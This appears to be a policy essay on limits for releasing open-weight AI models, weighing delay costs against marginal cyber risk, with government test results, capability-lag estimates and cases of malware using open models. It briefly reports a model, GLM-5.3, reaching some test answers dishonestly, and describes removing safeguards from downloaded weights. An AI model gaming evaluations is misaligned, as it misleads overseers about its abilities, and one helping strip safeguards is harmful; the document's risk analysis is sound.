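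A more basic assumption is that a model starts losing value when the developer finishes it, rather than at release. If interest starts only at release, a delay postpones revenue but destroys little of it. Hugging Face found that interest peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks, but it counted from release, so its finding can't show which assumption is right. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar models that were held back for different lengths of time. The truth is probably in between, because a delayed model still gets its burst of attention but faces stronger competition.

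The formula also assumes that the developer waits alone. If all its competitors have to wait equally long, it loses fewer customers to newer models, and so less revenue. Developers can also shorten the wait by testing a model while they are still training it. Z.ai needed two weeks for its safety work on GLM-5.3. With *H* at four months and 30% of revenue at stake, a wait of that length would have cost a little over 2% of revenue.

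American export controls imposed a similar delay on a closed developer in the summer of 2026, forcing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Because the formula assumes a constant rate of decline, it applies equally to an interruption later in a model's life, and it puts the loss at up to 11% of the models' remaining earnings. Yet Axios found at the end of July that business customers were still paying premium prices. Customers who already depend on a product may wait three weeks for it, while someone choosing between new open models has no reason to.

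Delaying weights would cost Z.ai little compared with what it spends on research. In the first half of 2026, it had a gross profit of 252 million yuan and spent 2,131 million yuan on research and development, so it was already making a large loss. If a three-month wait for weights reduced its revenue by 12% and its serving costs fell in proportion, its gross profit would fall by about 30 million yuan, adding slightly to that loss. A three-month wait for everything would cost about 103 million yuan.

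### Costs other than delay

Customers dislike not knowing whether they will be able to get the next model. After reports that Chinese officials might restrict downloads, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised anyone whose product depends on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider and not to build for a single model family. This advice is sensible, but it harms the developer even if the restriction never takes effect, because customers who have prepared to switch can leave easily.

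Developers create some of this uncertainty themselves. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says that a main reason people build on Chinese open models is that American ones are released irregularly. It proposes a predictable schedule, with each model released once it has passed an independent risk evaluation. A limit that required the regulator to answer by a firm deadline could therefore leave customers better informed than they are now, while an open-ended review would add to the uncertainty.

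Much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the developer's size. A hypothetical $2 million evaluation would be under 1% of what MiniMax spent on research and development in 2025, but it could be half the budget of a university group. Evaluating weights for release also takes more work than evaluating an API, because testers have to find out what the model does without its filters and what others could fine-tune it to do.

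A release limit would also add to developers' legal work. When Z.ai, then called Zhipu, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it told investors that it had to follow at least six sets of AI rules, that this was a heavy burden, and that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). One of those rules made Zhipu responsible for stopping the spread of information that the government considers illegal, so the filing shows the burden that AI regulation in general places on a Chinese developer, before any release limit is added.

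Liability for other people's actions is potentially the largest of these costs, and the hardest to estimate. A developer held legally responsible for every altered copy of its published weights carries a risk it can neither observe nor reduce. If the chance of a $500 million claim were one in a thousand each year, the average cost would be only $500,000 a year, but the claim itself would take more than a third of the $1.32 billion that MiniMax held in June 2026. A start-up with almost no money has less to lose, so strict liability would discourage rich developers more than poor ones. A duty to take reasonable precautions before release is easier to bear, because the developer can know whether it has complied.

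Finally, some users who turn to a rival's open model during the delay will stay there. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen on its own data would have to repeat the work to move to another model. The delay formula leaves out both this lasting loss of users and the effect on investors. Hedlin writes that some open-weight developers already report trouble raising capital, because the business looks less attractive when the weights are free.

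### The objection that open models add little danger

Much of the developers' case appears in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that 25 companies and groups published on 24 July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days later.

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since altered copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they want protections to address demonstrated harms. Others argue that a new open model adds little to what criminals could already do with existing models and tools.

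This is a factual claim about marginal risk. The best reply is that an open model lacks the monitoring that comes with the existing closed models. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, a release gives everyone unmonitored use of capabilities that about half a year earlier were available only through services whose operators could refuse or report a customer.

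Experiments can settle how much a particular model adds by comparing what people achieve with it to what they achieve with the tools they already had. A reassuring result for one model doesn't apply to a stronger successor. Z.ai evidently thought GLM-5.3 differed enough from its earlier models to justify holding it back.

### The objection that defenders and researchers need them

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models. Their best example is the break-in at Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the company's staff turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also counts authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data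 among the legitimate uses of open models.

The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but it is weaker evidence against a delay. GLM-5.2 came out in June, about a month before the attack, so a three-month delay would have left the staff with an older model such as GLM-5, released in February. Repeating the forensic work with GLM-5 would test whether it would have been good enough. Closed developers could also reduce defenders' need for models they control by placing fewer restrictions on those they have verified, but Hugging Face evidently couldn't get such access in time.

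Amodei disputes the more general claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite "at least as likely". In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it the same day. The objection may therefore hold for software even if it fails for biology. Testing it for software requires evidence on whether owners install repairs faster than attackers exploit the flaws.

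Researchers have a separate need for open models, because they can modify them and study how they work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". That is a good argument against a ban, but it is less persuasive against a limit on the newest models, since researchers could still study everything already public.

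The signatories go further and compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect for faults. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) points out an important flaw in the comparison. A programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way. Outsiders can still find some faults by testing the model, but a test can miss a behaviour nobody thought to look for.

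### The objection that limits entrench closed companies

Open models let small companies compete without training a model of their own. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition between the companies that host them also pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If a limit removes the open models, customers have to buy from a few closed developers, who can then charge more. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies turn the rules against their competitors.

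The reply is that the effect depends on whom the limit covers and for how long. Earlier open models continue to compete during a delay. A rule can also exempt weaker models and require the same tests of closed developers, as Amodei proposes. The problem remains, because the rule would still cover the strong open models, which worry closed developers most. A closed developer can also sell as soon as its model passes the test, while an open one may have to wait longer because its model has to be safe without filters.

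Price data could show how large the effect is. If closed developers cut their prices soon after a strong open model appears, but not where no open equivalent exists, delaying open releases would cost customers money. But how much concentration a society should accept in return for more safety is a political judgement that data can't determine.

### The objection that limits hand the market to the other country

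The signatories warn against "premature restrictions" that could drive innovation overseas. Hedlin also objects on safety grounds, arguing that if the United States gave up on open weights, other countries would use Chinese ones, some of them more dangerous. American closed models couldn't displace them, Hedlin argues, because closed models often cost more and users can't modify them or run them on their own machines.

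Chinese companies give their own government much the same warning, so each government hears that its caution will benefit the other country. Each warning may be accurate if the other country does nothing. Judging how far the warnings hold if both countries act, or if one follows later, requires comparing the two countries' choices, which can't be done from a single developer's losses.

For the United States, the objection also depends on how much of the market American developers still have to lose. Chinese developers were already well ahead in open models by the end of 2025, so an American limit would mainly slow efforts to regain the lead with models such as Reflection's Beam.

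Usage records from hosts before and after a postponed release would help show how many users change models during a delay and how many return. Customers who reach many models through one marketplace can switch away and back in minutes, but those who have fine-tuned a model are much harder to win back.

### The objection that nobody can contain published files

This objection is partly true, and both sides accept that no limit can recall models people have already downloaded. Anthropic treats this as a reason to check a model before publication, while some opponents conclude that limits are pointless.

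A stronger form of the argument is that holding a model back achieves little if a developer outside the limit will publish an equally capable one within weeks. Mishcon de Reya similarly doubts that restrictions would keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. How much a limit achieves depends on how soon an equivalent model appears, which observers can measure from past releases. A two-month delay may still be useful if software companies use it to fix the flaws the model can find. It does little against a danger that takes years to prepare for, unless further protections follow.

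### What American developers have opposed since 2024

In February 2024, the US government first asked the public whether it should restrict models with widely available weights. An executive order by President Biden had required the consultation, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran. It drew more than 300 responses, including some from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla defending open release. In its report that July, the NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, which was the result developers wanted. But it also advised the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

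The fight over California's SB 1047 was harsher. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over disasters, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Meta objected that anyone publishing weights would take on an intolerable legal risk. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill.

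Legislators changed the bill in response. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and a company that spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model would have become responsible for the resulting model. These changes addressed much of the objection about copies held by strangers, but most opponents still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost even though small models could also be dangerous. The veto was therefore not a judgment about open weights.

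When the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy in early 2025, Meta warned that restrictions on American open models would help Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, and Andreessen Horowitz asked the government to regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models. At a trade fair in Beijing in July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called China's open-source AI a catalyst for global progress. Meta's position had become less firm by then, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote that month that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

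The letter of July 2026 came after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese models, and while officials were considering sanctions over alleged theft of American technology. The letter didn't mention China. It asked Congress and the administration to avoid early restrictions, widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

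That number somewhat overstates the breadth of support. Huxiu noticed that the first 25 names included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that those two firms had taken the lead in founding.

Many signatories would also profit from what they asked for. Shepard (2026) observes that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales, and *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight AI over five years. Microsoft rents out computers that run open models. It is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, and 吕 interprets its signature as a hedge against depending on a single closed supplier. Cheap models would help the two investment firms by reducing what a start-up has to spend before it has anything to sell.

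### What closed developers gain, and what they have asked for

Just as cloud companies benefit from free models, closed developers would benefit from limits on open rivals, because a customer who can't download a good model has to buy access to one. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three closed-model leaders missing from the first list of signatories, would gain most from a crackdown. 吕 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to list their shares at valuations close to $1 trillion. Those valuations depend on high prices for access to closed models.

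The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. The Next Web points out that this makes Anthropic the only company in the debate with a direct commercial injury to complain about. A Moonshot executive denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited Moonshot's own design work.

The companies haven't all asked for the same things. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and recommended that allied countries bar Chinese models that violated privacy or created security risks. On 22 July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but hadn't explained how it would work. Within days, OpenAI and Google signed the letter in defence of open weights. Signing committed them to little,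 since the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and doesn't define the word.

Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and conceded that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition while doing nothing about criminals. He asked instead for three measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Though none of these bans open weights, together they would make it harder for Anthropic's strongest open rivals to train a model, improve it cheaply and release it on time.

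The testing proposal would apply to Anthropic too, so it is less suspect than a rule that applied only to competitors. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months, with civil penalties for noncompliance, while OpenAI supported a version without those provisions. But a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford these costs far more easily than a start-up.

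Closed developers don't always seek regulation to keep others out. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, even though it would have put heavy duties on open rivals. Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill and later told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Closed developers have also asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that promise regular open-weight releases. This condition would reduce the commercial advantage that the largest companies might gain by cooperating.

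### What Chinese companies told their regulators

Chinese developers made their case in private. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Financial Times described further consultations, led by the Ministry of Commerce, on whether foreigners should be able to download the models' weights.

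Industry participants reportedly warned the regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times report. The summary doesn't name the companies that gave the warning. The talks also covered training data, foreign takeovers and the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips overseas, so the warning may not have been mainly about weights. The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports* notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the Financial Times's account.

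The draft that followed in October was mild towards open releases and gave them an automatic licence. A developer worried about delay would have asked for something similar, though officials had their own reasons to keep Chinese models spreading. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release. If each new model had to wait six days, and revenue halved every four months, the developer would lose about 3% of the revenue that depends on the download.

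## Measuring what a release adds to the danger

Whether a delay is worth its cost to the developer depends on how much harm it prevents. The relevant measure is the release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what a criminal could already do by searching the web, buying hacking tools and running last year's open models.

### A procedure for one threat at a time

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate how much a release adds to the danger, adapted from computer security. The six steps are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, gather evidence of the risk that open models add, judge how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions.

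1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because writing malware and finding flaws in software are different tasks with different defences.
2. Establish what those attackers can do already, and how well existing defences stop them.
3. Test what the new model adds.
4. Subtract what defenders gain from having the same model.

Suppose criminals break into 100 small companies a year with existing tools, and a new model would raise that to 130 if nobody reacted. If the companies' security staff used the same model to prevent 20 break-ins a year, the marginal risk would be 10 break-ins a year. If they prevented 40, the release would make the companies safer.

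The result also depends on whether an analyst compares an open release with no release at all or with selling access to the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that an API is safe. Security staff ask models to find software flaws every day, so an API operator can't easily tell their requests from an attacker's. The operator can still refuse a request, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

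Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They then worked through two threats themselves. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, with victims already harmed and no good defence. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between them. Both assumptions were reasonable in early 2024, but they need rechecking with each stronger model.

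The method's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits such as cheaper software and faster research against the risk, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. They also acknowledge that it doesn't cover threats nobody has thought of.

Later researchers filled some of the gaps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, tells developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that a capable outsider could make from its weights. It also considers how much harm a society can absorb, which it calls societal resilience. The same model might be tolerable in a country whose hospitals update their software promptly but not in one where they don't. The framework also points out that an unskilled criminal doesn't need to alter a model, because a skilled team can do it once and pass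 the result on. Z.ai has an interest in how such a framework treats open models, but these additions mostly make the test harder to pass.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

The best-known worst-case test is from August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biological-threat tasks and hacking challenges. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance what was available.

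OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's reasons for releasing the weights. Its safety advisers accepted that the altered model stayed below "High", and another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

Open models have since moved well past gpt-oss. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability, on which gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and o3 scores 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 152. OpenAI had used o3 as a reassuring upper limit, and within nine months an open model had passed it in general ability. The index doesn't measure biology separately, so it can't show whether an open model has also passed o3 there. But nobody can now infer from the 2025 result that a leading open model is safe to publish.

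Another weakness of OpenAI's comparison with other open models is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can each add little enough risk to pass the test while the total risk grows. If ten releases each raise the chance of a successful attack by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the accumulated risk from time to time. An analyst could also compare each new model with both its immediate rivals and a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do in August 2025.

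### How many months open models trail

If the best closed models are the first to reach a dangerous ability, the capability lag gives a rough date for when everyone will have it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, estimates this lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that normally take an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

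The second test was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. In 2025 it had measured open models lagging closed ones by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

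The lag of four to seven months is for the best open model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

Epoch AI measures general ability instead. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and the longest was the wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed, so this was also roughly the gap between open and closed models.

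AISI reported on 8 December 2026, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published the weights in early November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index.

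| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 with closed ones, cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
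| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, cyber | About 5 months |

### Why a lag on tests can mislead

Some of the variation in the table comes from different definitions of catching up. For the same models and test results, Epoch AI's figure for early 2026 is four months if an open model has caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better, and six months if the open model must score higher.

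A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. An open model five months behind is nearly as good as the best closed model when closed models are improving slowly, but it may be unable to do things the best closed model does routinely when they are improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in ability it had ever recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

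Developers can prepare a model for well-known public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse relative to closed ones when the test questions are private. Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot published 35 test results for the model, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. A week later, it scored far behind the best American models on a government test of hacking ability.

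Models can also cheat on tests, and a score that includes answers reached that way overstates what the model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some of its correct answers dishonestly. However, GLM-5.3 also carried out multistage attacks in Irregular's tests.

Two other errors affect the lag in opposite directions. Closed developers don't always release their best models, so the real gap between the best closed and open models may be larger than the measured one. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and a determined attacker would. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself substantially understates the risk, because attackers combine it with tools and software that let it work unattended.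 Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the argument is plausible.

The lag is therefore useful for planning, but a regulator judging a particular release needs a test of that model on the threat in question.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American governments published the results of a joint test of the model's hacking ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, then the best open model for such work, and with the most capable American closed models. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what those models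 could do.

The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

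| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) gives the average score for the closed models in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the governments didn't name those models. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2, like Kimi K3, never reached arbitrary code execution.

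Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the simulated attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The governments concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without further help if someone told it to and gave it access.

Kimi K3 was well behind closed models, but criminals can't use those models with the safeguards off. For criminals, the marginal risk of its release should be measured against GLM-5.2, which they could already download. Kimi K3 got six steps further into the network than GLM-5.2 on average, so its release did add some risk.

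The test was small, and the governments called it preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. If the 41 tasks are a fair sample, no successes in 41 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route the designers had planted for the attacker to find. The weights weren't public yet, so the tests didn't measure what the model could do after an attacker had trained it further.

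### GLM-5.3, a month later

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete attacks by itself, which Kimi K3 had failed to do in July. Mythos Preview could do much the same, and in April Anthropic had considered it too dangerous for general release.

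In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks using other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. A change from zero to 4% matters a great deal to an attacker, who can try a hundred times, but an average over many tests can hide it.

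Anthropic's conclusions need support from elsewhere because it competes with Z.ai. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, provides some by ranking GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for cyber work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested a specific threat, so their experiment is a good case for the four steps.

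The threat is an attack on users of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the repaired browser reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Firefox has about 200 million users, who are exposed until the update arrives. Before AI, attackers could already exploit this period, but they needed expertise and time.

Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could do the work unaided for about $1,000 of computing. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox. Loading a web page in one of them would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. The model therefore adds a great deal for criminals with a little money and no expertise, but much less for a state's intelligence service, which already employs people who can do this.

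The fourth step is the hardest. Mozilla could shorten the period between fix and update, and use GLM-5.3 or a closed model to find flaws first. Defenders also gain from open models in general. Aspen Digital cites tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, for half the cost. Hugging Face's staff used the same model to contain the July intrusion. But these results are measured in test scores and money, while attackers' gains are measured in successful break-ins. Until someone measures both in the same unit, subtracting defenders' gains from attackers' remains a matter of judgment. For the Firefox threat, attackers' gain looks larger, because a defender has to update millions of browsers and an attacker needs only a few that are out of date.

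### Documented misuse, and how investigators identify the model

Laboratory tests show what criminals could do with a model, but evidence of actual misuse is much harder to obtain, because the developer of an open model can't see who is using it.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that had reached Ukrainian officials by email. It used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate the commands it ran on victims' machines. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. Investigators could identify the model because the malware's code contained the model's name and accessed it through Hugging Face's service.

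A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the model's name again appeared in the code. This one turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it showed what was possible but was not evidence of a crime.

In both cases the model's name was in the malware. An attacker who uses a model beforehand, on a private machine, to find a flaw or write an attack leaves no such evidence, and the resulting program may look like a person's work. Booz Allen mentions suspected Chinese attackers who, by mid-August 2026, had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country, but it doesn't say which model they used or whether it was open.

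Misuse is easier to trace when the model is closed. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude in a large espionage campaign, and it could describe what they did because their requests had passed through its computers. A list of known cases will therefore overstate the share that involve closed models. Tse and colleagues describe methods that hide an identifying mark in a model or its output, but these marks are harder to preserve once other people can change the weights.

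The number of newly discovered flaws doesn't measure misuse either, because it includes flaws that defenders report and repair, and those repairs reduce the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views after a wave of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", became public in October 2026. He thinks that much of the activity comes from defenders trying to repair the internet, and that overworked security teams may be a sign that the system is working.

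### How far hardware holds attackers back

Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Storing the weights therefore takes twelve chips, and in practice someone would probably use two servers with eight chips each. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from altered versions of the largest models comes mainly from well-funded groups.

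That excludes the teenager with a gaming computer but not a successful criminal gang. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, a figure assumed for illustration, sixteen of them cost about $1,500 a day. A ransomware gang that expects a payment of several hundred thousand dollars could easily afford to rent them for a week.

Most attackers wouldn't need to rent chips, because hosts sell access to the same models by the token. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. An attacker who uses a host gives up some privacy, because the host can read the requests. The main effect of a model's size may therefore be to push attackers towards companies that a government can regulate.

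This brake also weakens with time, because small models acquire abilities that once required large ones. Google's Gemma 3, an open model from March 2025 that is small enough to run on a good laptop, scores 131 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4, the best model in the world two years earlier, scores 126. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, size would keep the hacking abilities of today's largest open models off personal computers for about two years.

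### How much time defenders have, and what a limit adds

The capability lag between closed and open models also limits the danger a release adds. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before everyone else can look for the same ones. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before models like GLM-5.3 became available.

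A release limit mainly lengthens this period. If open models trail by four to seven months and every leading open developer must wait another three months before publishing weights, criminals get the ability after seven to ten months. The ability still spreads, so the value of the limit depends on what defenders can finish in the extra time.

If defenders close half of the remaining openings every *F* months, the share still open after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*F*), the same formula as for a model's falling revenue. The table shows the share still open when criminals get the model.

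| Time to close half the openings | Lag of 4 months | With a 3-month limit | Lag of 7 months | With a 3-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| 5 years | 95% | 92% | 92% | 89% |

With a lag of seven months, the limit helps most in the middle row, where it closes another 13% of the openings. Defenders who work very quickly have nearly finished by then anyway. Where defence takes years, as Amodei argues it does for biological weapons, three months make little difference. A government that fears such a weapon would need a much longer delay or a different measure, perhaps safer training methods that try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

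The values of *F* are assumptions, and the real ones differ between products. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may run the same equipment for a decade, and if nobody can update it, the extra months make no difference. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws, so the share never falls to zero, although the formula implies that it does.

Defenders can use the extra time only if they have access to a model that finds the flaws. During Project Glasswing, selected organisations had that access but most software companies didn't, so for most of them the useful period was shorter than the measured lag. The extra time also ends as soon as a developer not bound by the limit publishes an equally capable model.

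Another such period has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two closed OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every run they completed. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately built way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. With a lag of four to seven months from the report's publication, an open model would have the same ability between April and July 2027. If every leading developer observed a three-month limit, that would move to between July and October.

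## Checking what United States policy wants and what its law reaches

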